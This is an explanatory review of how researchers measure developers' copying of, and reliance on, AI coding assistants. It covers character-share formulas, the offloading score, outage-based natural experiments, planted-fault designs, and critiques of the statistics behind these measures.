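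Google has published a formula based on typing. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, define the share of code that engineers create with AI completion as

accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters).

The share was 50% in June 2024. The denominator excludes pasted text, so an engineer who accepts 600 characters, types 600 and pastes 800 has a share of 50%, although AI completion supplied only 30% of the characters that went into the file. The formula also doesn't subtract accepted characters that the engineer later deletes.

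For the invented session with the agent, these definitions give very different results:

| Measure | Calculation, in lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 60/120 | 50% |
| Code survival rate | 60/100 | 60% |
| Agent's share of the commit (SWE-chat) | 60/80 | 75% |
| Claude Code's matching rule | 60/80 to 70/80 | 75% to 88% |
| Google's 2024 formula | 120/(120 + 20) | 86% |

The range for Claude Code depends on how heavily the user edited the ten rewritten lines. Google's formula gives a high figure because its numerator includes all 120 lines the agent produced, half of which were not committed in that form.

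According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Sundar Pichai put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50% for June 2024, twice Pichai's figure for that year, so the two series probably measure different things. The 75% may not be a share of typed and accepted characters, and it can't be compared directly with Chandra and Tabachnyk's 50%.

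## Testing whether more copying means more reliance

These percentages measure how much AI code ended up in a project. To test whether they also measure reliance, researchers can change something known to affect reliance and see whether the percentages change too.

In their time-pressure experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues compared several existing measures, including the fraction of code attributed to AI, with a new one they call the offloading score.

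### How the offloading score works

Padmakumar and colleagues found their 40 developers through the freelancing platform Upwork. Each developer built one of four small web applications: a work timer that suggests activities for breaks, a recipe finder, a board for arranging images or a project planner. For each application, five developers had one hour and five had four hours, assigned at random. A recording tool captured their keystrokes, mouse actions and screenshots. The score comes from these recordings:

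1. A language model turns the recording into a list of *n* workflow steps, such as writing a function or checking a button in the browser.
2. GPT-5.2 picks out the steps in which the developer used AI.
3. For each of these, GPT-5.2 writes out the steps that an average user would have needed to get the same result without AI.
4. Putting those steps in place of the AI-assisted ones gives an imagined workflow of *m* steps. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*.

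Suppose a session has ten steps, two of which used AI. If the model estimates that those two would have taken five and seven steps by hand, the workflow without AI has 8 + 12 = 20 steps. The score is then (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5, meaning the AI saved half of the steps. All steps count equally, so handing the AI one hard decision may add less to the score than handing it several routine edits.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
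|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that used AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Fraction of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The average offloading score was higher in the one-hour group for all four applications. Developers with higher scores also tended to feel that the finished project was less their own (a correlation of −0.37).

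Padmakumar and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label how developers used each AI output. The one-hour group reused 25.6% of outputs directly and rejected 15.6%, while the four-hour group reused 11.9% directly and rejected 22.8%. The labels matched human judgment about 81% of the time. If the labels are roughly right, developers under time pressure copied more.

### Is the score better than the fraction of AI code?

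Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the offloading score is more sensitive than existing measures. Their experiment is good evidence that the score responds to time pressure, but weak evidence that the fraction of AI code is unaffected by it. That fraction also moved in the expected direction, and with only 20 people per group, a real effect of that size would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

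The two measures also do not necessarily differ just because one result is significant and the other is not. Showing a difference would require testing it directly, for example by comparing how strongly each measure correlates with the time limit. The published correlations are 0.37 for the offloading score and 0.17 for code attributed to AI, but the second does not fit its *p*-value of 0.072. With two groups of 20, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.29, while *p* = 0.072 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. The two figures may come from different versions of the measure. If the correlation is 0.29, it is only 0.08 below that of the offloading score, a difference far too small to establish with 40 people.

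The share of steps that used AI also distinguished the groups (*p* = 0.03). This share requires no estimate of what people would have done without AI, so it is unclear how much that estimate helps the score detect time pressure.

Padmakumar and colleagues estimated the fraction of code attributed to AI by applying rules to the recordings, not by measuring token overlap between logged AI outputs and the final code. Their software counted code as the developer's if it matched typed text, and as the AI's if it arrived in large pastes or if the recording suggested that the developer had applied AI changes. Retyped AI code would therefore count as the developer's. The main analysis used only strong evidence, which may be why the fractions are so low for people who were free to use coding agents. A looser version led to the same conclusions. Comparing the texts directly might have worked better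 or worse than either version.

The one-hour group also may not have felt much time pressure, since they found the task no more mentally demanding than the others did. Mental demand isn't the same as time pressure, and earlier research gives good reason to expect the time limit to have some effect. But if it changed reliance only a little, even a good measure could have missed the change.

### How far to trust the imagined steps

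The offloading score depends on a language model's estimate of how many steps the work would have taken. If the model in the ten-step example had estimated three and four steps instead of five and seven, the score would have been 0.33 instead of 0.5. That change is larger than the difference between the two groups of developers.

In one published example, a developer accepted several AI changes to make a page work on small screens. The model replaced this step with nine, including running the tests and writing a commit message, though a freelancer in a hurry might have skipped both. In another example, the developer asked how to add a button and read the AI's plan. The model's replacement included writing and testing the whole feature, but reading a plan doesn't save developers that work if they write the code themselves.

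Padmakumar and colleagues checked the estimates in several ways:

- Twenty developers each rated five of the imagined alternatives to their own AI-assisted steps. They agreed that over 60% were reasonable and disagreed with about 15%.
- Imagined workflows for four other programming tasks resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of people doing different ones.
- Scores hardly changed when another OpenAI model made the estimates or when a model reworded some of the steps.
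- Replacing 20% of the AI-assisted steps with their imagined alternatives lowered the average score by 12.9%.

The last result follows almost automatically from the formula, because the replacement raises *n* and leaves *m* unchanged. The other checks show that the imagined steps are plausible and consistent, but the score depends on how many there are. A stronger check would be to have developers do some of the same subtasks without AI and count the steps they take.

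### ChatGPT outages as a test of text overlap

A text-similarity measure passed a different test in two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) had homework from 113 students but no record of who used ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT for 50 solutions to each question and scored each student's final code by its similarity to the closest one. They calculated similarity using a version of Levenshtein distance, normalized to run from 0 to 1, and the average similarity was 0.42.

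Lehmann and colleagues then used OpenAI's records of service interruptions to calculate how long ChatGPT was down while each student worked on each question. Similarity was lower when outages were longer (*p* = 0.005), after controlling for the student, the question and the time spent on it. Students don't choose when ChatGPT goes down, and chance overlap alone would not fall during an outage, so this is good evidence that some of the similarity came from using ChatGPT.

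The outages show that similarity depends on whether students can use ChatGPT, but not that a student who scores 0.6 relied on it more than one who scores 0.5. That conclusion would also require similarity to stay the same when people copy more without relying more, and to fall only when they rely less, and neither is guaranteed.

### High overlap with little reliance

A developer can specify every function, its inputs, the data structure and the order of the checks, then have the AI write the code. The final code may match the AI output completely, although the developer made all the important choices. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers often worked with agents this way, directing them with their own plans and keeping control of the design.

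Students can do the same with a chatbot. Of 12 participants in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (2025) who generated code with ChatGPT, six asked for complete solutions and six asked for one part at a time. At least three of those who asked for parts tried to guide ChatGPT through subtasks based on their own approach. If these students kept all the code, their copy ratios would be as high as those of students who asked for everything at once.

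People who dictate a design still have the AI write the code, and the offloading score would count the steps this saves them. But they make most of the design choices themselves, so a copy ratio would be a poor guide to who designed the program.

Overlap can also come from details that the programmer didn't care about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) compares programming contest submissions from before and after AI assistants became common. The code became more alike in its text but not in its meaning, as measured using a language model's numerical representations. Among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed, the average difference in text fell by 0.032 by the first half of 2026 (*p* = 0.04), while the difference in meaning hardly changed (−0.002, *p* = 0.92). The text converged most in mundane parts of the code, which contestants probably don't specify when they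 prompt an assistant. This is consistent with AI filling in routine details while people still choose different approaches.

Overlap also overstates reliance when the AI output is a revision of the user's own code. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had six language models solve contest problems in Python, once from scratch and once by revising a human solution. The revised code's average similarity to the human solution ranged from 0.50 to 0.85 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Code that the models wrote from scratch scored between 0.21 and 0.27, so the revisions probably kept much of the human's code.

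Finally, people can paste more without doing less work. In the introductory course that began allowing AI in 2025, Fowles and colleagues found that students pasted about as often as the previous year's class but in larger blocks, and appeared to engage with the code just as much. The two classes may have differed in other ways, though, and the new course's interviews gave students a reason to study what they had pasted.

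### Low overlap with heavy reliance

Retyping AI code hides it from paste logs and from the attribution rules in the offloading experiment, but not from a comparison of the texts. Translation into another programming language hides it from both. Suppose a user asks for `sum_even` in Python and then rewrites it in JavaScript:

```
function sumEven(nums) {
    let total = 0;
    for (const n of nums) {
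        if (n % 2 === 0) {
            total += n;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

The user has kept the assistant's algorithm, structure and all the variable names. But the two versions share at most three tokens in a row, so a comparison of five-token runs would find no copying.

A user can also take an algorithm from the AI and write all the code themselves. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), solutions to algorithmic problems were more alike when participants used a language model, even after the researchers excluded incorrect solutions. This suggests that the participants converged on a narrower set of algorithms. The effect did not appear in system design tasks, where participants planned an application. The contest submissions showed the opposite pattern, because their text converged while their meaning stayed diverse. But the two studies used different tasks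 and measures of similarity, and they don't settle how often AI changes people's choice of algorithm.

An assistant's suggestion may also discourage people from looking for other approaches. Participants in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) suggested that assistants present several solutions, partly to help developers who get stuck on one. A programmer who rewrites every line of the first suggestion without considering another approach has a low copy ratio but has still let the AI choose the design.

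Following an AI's advice on which library to use can involve even less copying. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) finds that language models systematically favor Python and widely used libraries, and warns that they may overlook newer libraries that suit a project better. If a developer asks which library to use and then writes the program alone, the answer may affect all the code that follows, but the only match with the AI output may be the library's name. Removing imports before the comparison could hide even that match.

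### AI influence on names and coding style

Some evidence suggests that AI assistants are changing how people name things in code. Xu and colleagues examined about a million source files from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake case, which joins lowercase words with underscores as in `sum_even`, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also grew longer. Language models use snake case more than the human programmers they were compared with, and they also tend to write longer names.

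Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found similar patterns in a broader sample of public repositories in six programming languages. They searched the descriptions of code changes for the names of AI tools such as Claude and Copilot. In Python repositories where they found one, function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the others. Python naming styles also became more uniform. The average difference between repositories was 19.7% smaller among those created in the third quarter of 2025 than among those created in early 2023.

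Neither result shows that AI caused the change. Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before AI assistants became common. Tamura and Tsugawa warn that a mention of an AI tool doesn't mean the tool wrote the code. The message may describe a feature that uses AI, and many people who use assistants never mention them.

Even if AI did cause the change, these data can't show whether people picked up the AI's habits or committed names the AI wrote. Only the first would be influence without copying. To separate the two, researchers could compare the names the same programmers choose when working without AI, before and after they start using an assistant. A randomized experiment would be better, because programmers' habits also change with experience and the projects they join.

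### Why copying can correlate with outcomes it didn't cause

Researchers often want to know whether people who copy more produce worse code or learn less. A confounder, something that affects both copying and the outcome, can make the two correlated even if neither causes the other.

Skill is an obvious confounder. Suppose beginners copy 80% of their code and score 50 on a test, while experienced programmers copy 20% and score 80. Across both groups, people who copy more would score lower, even if copying made no difference within either group. Skill may also affect how much copying varies. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail, while novices alternated between relying too much on agents and avoiding them. A group of novices could therefore include both very high and very low copying ratios.

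Task difficulty can have a similar effect, because people may ask for more help with problems they would have done badly on anyway. For example, the learners with Codex used it more on later topics. The task can also raise overlap without any copying. The detailed requirements of the number-guessing exercise in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* probably had this effect.

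Lehmann and colleagues controlled for each student and each question to account for stable differences in skill and difficulty. Those controls don't account for a student who is tired or short of time one week, and so copies more and works less carefully. A tight deadline can cause mistakes even in code that nobody copied, because people have less time to test it. The random time limits in the offloading experiment could show whether a measure changes under time pressure, but not whether copying caused any problems.

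The quality of the AI's answers is harder to control for. When an answer is correct, people have more reason to keep it, and keeping it improves the result. Correct code that a student writes alone may also resemble the AI's correct code. In the Dutch courses, code identical to a ChatGPT solution was associated with a grade 0.18 higher, on a 0-to-1 scale, than code with no similarity to one. When Lehmann and colleagues used only the variation in similarity that came from outages, the estimate was −0.35 and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the original correlation may exist because correct solutions look alike. This explanation is plausible, but the new estimate had a standard error of 0.56, so the data are also compatible with copying raising the grade by 0.18 or more.

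The same analysis found that greater similarity on earlier questions led to lower grades on later ones (*p* = 0.002). This is stronger evidence of harm than a simple correlation, because students had no control over the outages. But an outage cuts students off from ChatGPT's explanations as well as its solutions, so the estimate may not reflect the effect of copied code alone.

The interface can change both how people copy and how much they rely on the AI. When Lehmann and colleagues taught people Python in a laboratory experiment, the computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting. The researchers repeated the experiment three weeks later with pasting enabled. Participants with access to ChatGPT sent it an average of 7.71 messages, compared with 4.45 in the first experiment. They asked for about three more solutions on average, but not more explanations. They also completed more exercises,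 but understood the material less well relative to the number of exercises they completed.

Being able to paste therefore made copying easier and also increased reliance itself. Lehmann and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two versions, but the participants without ChatGPT performed about equally well in both, so a difference between the groups is a less likely explanation.

Olatunji, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Copy/Paste*, deliberately made pasting harder by instructing GPT-5.2 to put invisible characters inside the names in its code. The code looked normal but often failed to run when pasted. In a pilot with 18 participants, those who got this version reported less direct copying than the others (3.83 against 5.00 on a five-point scale, for the first task) and much more editing (4.00 against 1.00). They also said they understood the code better (4.50 against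 3.00).

These are self-reports from very few people; judging by the averages, at least one group had only six members. It is also unclear how participants edited the code. Some may have worked through it and changed it, while others may have retyped it or deleted the invisible characters. Olatunji and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to log every exchange with the AI to tell thoughtful editing from a workaround. A participant who merely retyped the AI output would report less pasting, but the final code would match that output as closely as before once the researcher had removed the invisible characters from the output.

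## Separating over-reliance from justified copying

Suppose an assistant gives two programmers the same 100 equally long suggestions, 80 correct and 20 faulty. Programmer X copies all 80 correct suggestions and 2 of the faulty ones. Programmer Y copies 62 correct suggestions and all 20 faulty ones. Both have an output-side share of 82%, but X copied only 10% of the faulty suggestions, while Y copied all of them.

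### Separate rates for correct and faulty output

| | Copied | Not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | Justified copying: X 80, Y 62 | Under-reliance: X 0, Y 18 |
| Faulty suggestion | Over-reliance: X 2, Y 20 | Justified rejection: X 18, Y 0 |

The over-reliance rate, *o*, is the share of faulty suggestions that are copied. The under-reliance rate, *u*, is the share of correct suggestions that are not copied. X has an over-reliance rate of 10% and an under-reliance rate of zero. Y's rates are 100% and 22.5%.

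If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the overall copy rate is

*c* = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.82, this gives *o* = 0.1 + 4*u*, so the over-reliance rate could be anything from 10% to 100%. The minimum is 10% because someone who copies 82 of 100 suggestions when only 80 are correct must have copied at least two of the 20 faulty ones. If the copy rate were below 80%, there would be no such minimum. A study that reports only an overall rate, as Perry and colleagues did for secure and insecure outputs together, leaves *o* and *u* unknown.

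Both rates are needed because someone who copies nothing has an over-reliance rate of zero. Someone who copies 82% of suggestions at random will have an over-reliance rate of about 82% and an under-reliance rate of about 18%. X does much better than random copying, and Y does worse, perhaps because the faulty suggestions looked more polished.

The share of copied code that is faulty is a different measure from the over-reliance rate, and it depends heavily on the assistant's accuracy. Someone who copies everything from an assistant that is right 99% of the time ends up with only 1% faulty code, but has an over-reliance rate of 100% because they copied every faulty suggestion.

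A programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion without checking it may still be behaving sensibly. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always finds the fault if there is one. If one suggestion in five is faulty, finding each fault takes 15 minutes of checking on average. If one in a hundred is faulty, it takes five hours. Skipping the check would then be reasonable for a script that the programmer will run once, but not for code that handles payments. The over-reliance rate measures how often people accept faulty suggestions. Judging whether they should have checked also requires knowing how long it takes to find a fault and how much harm a missed one would do.

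The rate at which users accept faulty code is hard to estimate for good assistants, because they produce few faults. X accepted 2 of 20 faults, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. If there had been only five faults and X had accepted none, the interval would run from 0% to 52%. Researchers can plant faults to get a larger sample and know exactly where each one is.

### Impossible suggestions in a study of personalisation

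In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test whether people rely more on a chatbot that knows something about them. On five consecutive days, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a language model. The model had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and neither for a control group.

After the last conversation, participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 AI suggestions and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Akbulut and colleagues defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in a participant's submission.

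The group with conversation summaries submitted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than the control group, and the group with survey profiles submitted 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The standard errors were 0.20, so the data rule out increases of much more than half a suggestion out of ten.

The group with conversation summaries also submitted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (*p* = 0.027, uncorrected for the number of outcomes tested). A count of all copied suggestions would have been 0.6 higher, which might have looked like greater over-reliance, although most of the increase came from suggestions worth copying. But the confidence intervals for the two increases overlap, so it isn't certain that the summaries affected the two kinds of suggestions differently.

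Participants had little financial reason to leave out the impossible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues offered $0.10 for each valid use, up to 20, plus $2 if all 20 were plausible, and said that copying carried no penalty. Someone who pasted all 20 suggestions could expect $1, the same as someone who submitted only the ten plausible ones. (In the end, everyone got the maximum bonus.) Some participants may have noticed that a suggestion was impossible and left it in to save effort.

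Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. A magnetised paperclip can work as a compass needle, and people have picked locks with paperclips.

One strength of the design is that planted errors can reveal copying. Finding the idea of slicing bread with a paperclip in a submission is good evidence that it came from the AI, because few people would think of it. The count of plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, probably includes some coincidences, since many people would think of those themselves.

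### Planting faults in code

Code suits this method better than paperclips do, because a test can show whether an output is faulty. In the `sum_even` exercise, a researcher could change the assistant's condition to `if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0`. The function would still work for most lists but would leave out negative even numbers, so it would return 4 instead of 2 for `[-2, 4]`.

An experiment could work as follows:

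1. For each task, prepare a correct AI output and a faulty one that differ only in a single known fault. The task description should make clear that it is a fault, here by saying that the list may contain negative numbers.
2. Write tests that the correct version passes. The faulty version should fail only the tests aimed at the fault. Participants can run their own tests but don't see these.
3. Choose at random which participants get the faulty version of each task, and give everyone mostly correct outputs.
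4. Have another group do the tasks without AI, to see how often people make the same mistake alone.
5. Save the code after every paste, edit and test run, then run the hidden tests on the final code.
6. Afterwards, tell participants which outputs were faulty and show them the corrections.

Some tasks make any fault harder to notice. Randomly assigning which outputs are faulty lets researchers compare how often people keep the correct and faulty versions of the same output. The proportion of faulty outputs also matters. If half are faulty, as in the paperclip task, participants may become more suspicious than usual. If only two in ten are faulty, each person's over-reliance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so only group averages are very informative.

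Debriefing needs more care in a coding study than it did in the paperclip study. Akbulut and colleagues' published debriefing text covers over-reliance and includes a warning that the chatbot did not behave like a commercial one, but it doesn't identify the impossible suggestions. A participant who still believes that a paperclip can slice bread will probably come to no harm, but a programmer might reuse a planted security flaw at work. If the study is part of a course, the planted faults should not lower anyone's grade.

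Researchers also have to decide how the assistant should respond when a participant questions the fault. Liu and colleagues planted errors in summaries and travel plans and instructed their chatbot to defend those errors. This keeps the error the same for everyone, but it measures how people respond to an assistant that corrects itself less readily than most. In a study of code, it would be more realistic to let the assistant correct the fault once a participant reports a failing case.

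*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a version of this design in a programming class, covering 2,636 sessions and 6,071 student follow-ups to buggy code. Some of the bugs were the AI's own mistakes, and the researchers injected the others. The injected bugs came with feedback because the aim was to teach students to review code. The students' responses are therefore better evidence of how they repair bugs than of whether they would notice them unprompted.

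Participants may also accept a planted fault because they looked for faults but lacked the skill to find it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) separates skill from over-reliance by warning participants to distrust the AI and paying them to do so. A coding experiment could add a group that is warned and paid in the same way. If ordinary participants accept 60% of the planted faults and warned participants accept 45%, then greater suspicion would have prevented about a quarter of the accepted faults. The rest would have been too hard for these participants to find even when they were looking.

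### Faults that users copy and then repair

Programmers often have to paste code before they can test it, so pasting a faulty function is not over-reliance in itself. Suppose two programmers each receive 20 faulty outputs. One pastes all 20 and repairs 15, while the other pastes only five and repairs none. Both submit 25% of the faults, but the first checks code after pasting it and the second rejects most bad code beforehand. A study should report how many faults people pasted, repaired and submitted, but count only the submitted ones towards the over-reliance rate.

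A copy ratio can fail to show that a user repaired the AI's code. The faulty `sum_even` has 30 tokens, including four in `and n > 0` that cause the fault. If a user pastes the function and deletes those four, all 26 remaining tokens match the AI output, so the user-side share is 100%, the same as for a user who leaves the fault in. The output-side share falls only from 100% to 87%.

Researchers should therefore score whether the user kept the fault, rather than how much of the output they copied. A user who copies most of a faulty function but leaves out the faulty condition has not accepted the fault, while one who rewrites the function but keeps the condition has accepted it. The hidden tests classify both cases correctly.

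The saved versions are still useful, because a fault can disappear without anyone noticing it. A user might delete the function after changing the design, or the assistant might remove the fault while adding a feature. A test with negative numbers followed by a change to the condition is a better sign that the user found the fault than its disappearance alone. If the user's repair doesn't work, the fault still counts as submitted, but the attempt shows that the user did not accept the code uncritically.

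### Evidence that users checked the code

Some researchers define over-reliance by how people check code. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, describes it as accepting AI output without sufficient validation. By that definition, a programmer who pastes a function without reading it is over-relying even if the function is correct.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99.1% said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Those who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53). But both answers are self-reported, and people who want to appear careful might overstate how carefully they read and understate how often they accept buggy code.

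Logs avoid this problem but can be hard to interpret. Davalos and Zhang tested whether timing alone reveals what they call wholesale delegation, in which someone pastes almost everything from the AI and edits it lightly. They had real sessions of people writing and programming, with and without AI, but no public dataset of wholesale pasting, so they simulated it. For programming, they generated 150 sessions with one or two large insertions near the start, followed by small edits with timing taken from real sessions without AI.

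They then trained a classifier on features such as the size of the largest insertion and the amount of deletion. It achieved an F1 score of 0.997 on the simulated programming sessions. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) It was much worse at distinguishing real programming with AI from real programming without it, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.59. It misclassified only one of the 219 real programming sessions as wholesale delegation.

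The near-perfect score is weak evidence that the method would detect real wholesale pasting. The largest insertion typically supplied 82% of all inserted code in the simulated sessions, compared with 8% in the real ones. Davalos and Zhang built the simulation that way, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the separation. Pasting in chunks reduced detection to 82.5%, and they note that retyping the code at a natural pace would evade a method based only on timing.

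False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students paste everything and the classifier catches them all. With one false alarm per 219 honest sessions, it would also flag four or five of the other 980 students. But one error in 219 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%, which would mean about 25 false alarms, more than the 20 correct flags. Davalos and Zhang say that a flag should only lead to a conversation with the student.

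Even a correct flag would not establish over-reliance, if that means accepting faulty code. Programmer X could read a correct function in the chat window, test it elsewhere and paste it whole. Timing data may contain some signs of checking. For example, writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion. But a log can't show whether they spent that time evaluating the suggestion or thinking about the next sentence.

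Liu and colleagues compared participants' behaviour with their over-reliance scores. In the article task (11 planted errors) and the travel task (20), the score was the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's submission. They split the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar sequences of actions and looked for groups with unusually high or low scores.

In the travel task, people in the high-scoring groups usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. People in the low-scoring groups did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.

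However, part of the link between copying and over-reliance comes from how the measure is calculated. If two people check nothing, one who uses half of the chatbot's advice will submit about 50% of the errors, and one who uses all of it will submit about 100%. The second person used more text but checked it no less carefully. A fairer measure would divide the number of errors in a submission by the number in the passages that the person used.

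Signs of checking can be misleading too. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, one high-scoring group of nine people stopped to question the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answers. One participant wrote that "it convinced me". Questioning the assistant is a weak check because the same system supplies both the answer and its defence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that some studies found inspecting a program's output data to be a successful check, while others found that it made people overconfident in wrong results. A log should therefore record which checks people made, and researchers should know whether those checks could have revealed the fault.

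### Copying correct code without understanding it

When the user's goal is to learn, copying can be over-reliance even if the code is perfect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

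The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*p* = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give this difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how AI code reached the file. Nine people pasted it, nine retyped it, four did both, and four mostly wrote their own code. Quiz scores did not differ notably between those who pasted and those who retyped, though the pasters finished faster. In this case, comparing the texts, which treats pasted and retyped code alike, seems to reflect what people learned better than a paste log would.

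With nine people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even a difference as large as the overall gap between developers with and without AI would fail to reach significance about 70% of the time. The developers also chose for themselves whether to paste or retype. The result gives no reason to think that retyping helps, so it doesn't support blocking paste to make students learn, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

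What people asked the assistant was more closely related to their scores:

| How developers used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
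| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The four people in the first row and the two in the fourth may have had almost the same copy ratio. Shen and Tamkin note that the two approaches look nearly identical except for the follow-up questions, but the groups averaged 39% and 86% respectively. People who kept asking the AI to check or fix their code scored lowest, although this behavior might look like careful verification in a log.

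These groups are very small, and people who already understood the subject better may have asked better questions. Anthropic notes in its summary that this analysis doesn't establish a causal link, and that the quiz came shortly after the task, so the scores may not predict what people would remember later.

Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters, but they have the same limitation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants in both cases chose how to use the AI, so testing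 whether copying itself causes the harm would require randomly assigning people to receive solutions or explanations.

Whether the developers in the Trio experiment over-relied on AI depends on what they were trying to achieve. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Goedecke argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that employers pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn, so using AI can be the right choice even if they learn less from each task. This is a fair objection to calling every low quiz score over-reliance, but it is weaker when the engineer will later have to maintain the code or supervise an AI that writes it. Those tasks involve debugging, and the largest gap in the Trio quiz was on debugging questions.

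Goedecke also calculates that AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent most of their time retyping. This helps estimate what people who paste might gain, but it is no longer a randomised comparison, because it removes slow people from the AI group and no one from the other group.

### The recall test and its excluded users

Excluding people after seeing the results is a larger problem in a test of the offloading score, which estimates the share of work steps that AI saved a developer. Padmakumar and colleagues asked each of their 40 developers ten questions about the application they had just built, such as how it stored data. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the code. If greater reliance leaves people with less understanding of their own code, developers with high offloading scores should remember less.

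The correlation between offloading score and recall was −0.145. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative relationship or none. The strongest of the other reliance measures had a correlation of −0.101, which is practically the same.

Padmakumar and colleagues then set aside a cluster of 11 developers who had moderate to high offloading scores and high recall. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.440. They suggest that these 11 had used AI to learn, so their high reliance may have been appropriate. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build.

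The trouble is that removing people who score high on both measures makes a correlation more negative even if the measures are unrelated. Suppose 40 people divide evenly into four groups of ten:

| | Low recall | High recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliance | 10 | 10 |
| High reliance | 10 | 10 |

The correlation is zero, but it becomes −0.5 after removing the ten people with high reliance and high recall. The exclusion could therefore account for most or all of the change from −0.145 to −0.440.

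The two correlations may use different outcomes. The figure that compares the reliance measures uses a yes-or-no version of recall, based on whether the average score reached 0.33, while the plot with the excluded cluster shows the average score itself.

The learning explanation could be right, but it would be more convincing if fewer of the other 29 developers had also used AI for features they couldn't build themselves. A fair test would identify the learners from their survey answers before anyone looks at their recall, then calculate the correlation separately for learners and everyone else.

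The exclusion also limits how researchers can use the result. Padmakumar and colleagues propose a threshold above which an offloading score would indicate over-reliance without a recall test. But they identified the exceptions partly by their high recall. Without that test, a new user who relies heavily on AI and understands the code would look the same as one who relies on it just as heavily and doesn't understand the code.

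### The evidence each claim needs

The results in the last column count against a claim only if the estimates are precise, so a statistically insignificant difference in a small study is not enough.

| Claim | Minimum design | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A user copied a passage from the AI | Timestamped AI outputs and drafts, and a baseline from people who never saw the outputs | The user wrote the passage before the AI produced it |
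| The AI influenced users' code | Random assignment to work with or without the AI | The two groups write the same kind of code |
| Users relied on the AI for decisions | Each user's own solution before seeing the AI's | Users keep their own choices wherever the AI's differ |
| Users relied on the AI for work | Random assignment to work with or without the AI, and a record of each step | Users do as much of the work themselves with the AI as without it |
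| Users accepted faults from the AI | Correct and faulty versions of the same outputs, assigned at random, and tests of the final code | Faults are no more common after a faulty output than after a correct one |
| Users accepted faults because they were not suspicious enough | The same, plus a group that the researchers warn about faults and pay to find them | The warned group submits just as many faults |
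| Accepting code unchecked was unjustified | Estimates of the fault rate, the cost of checking and the cost of a missed fault | Checking costs more than the faults it would prevent |
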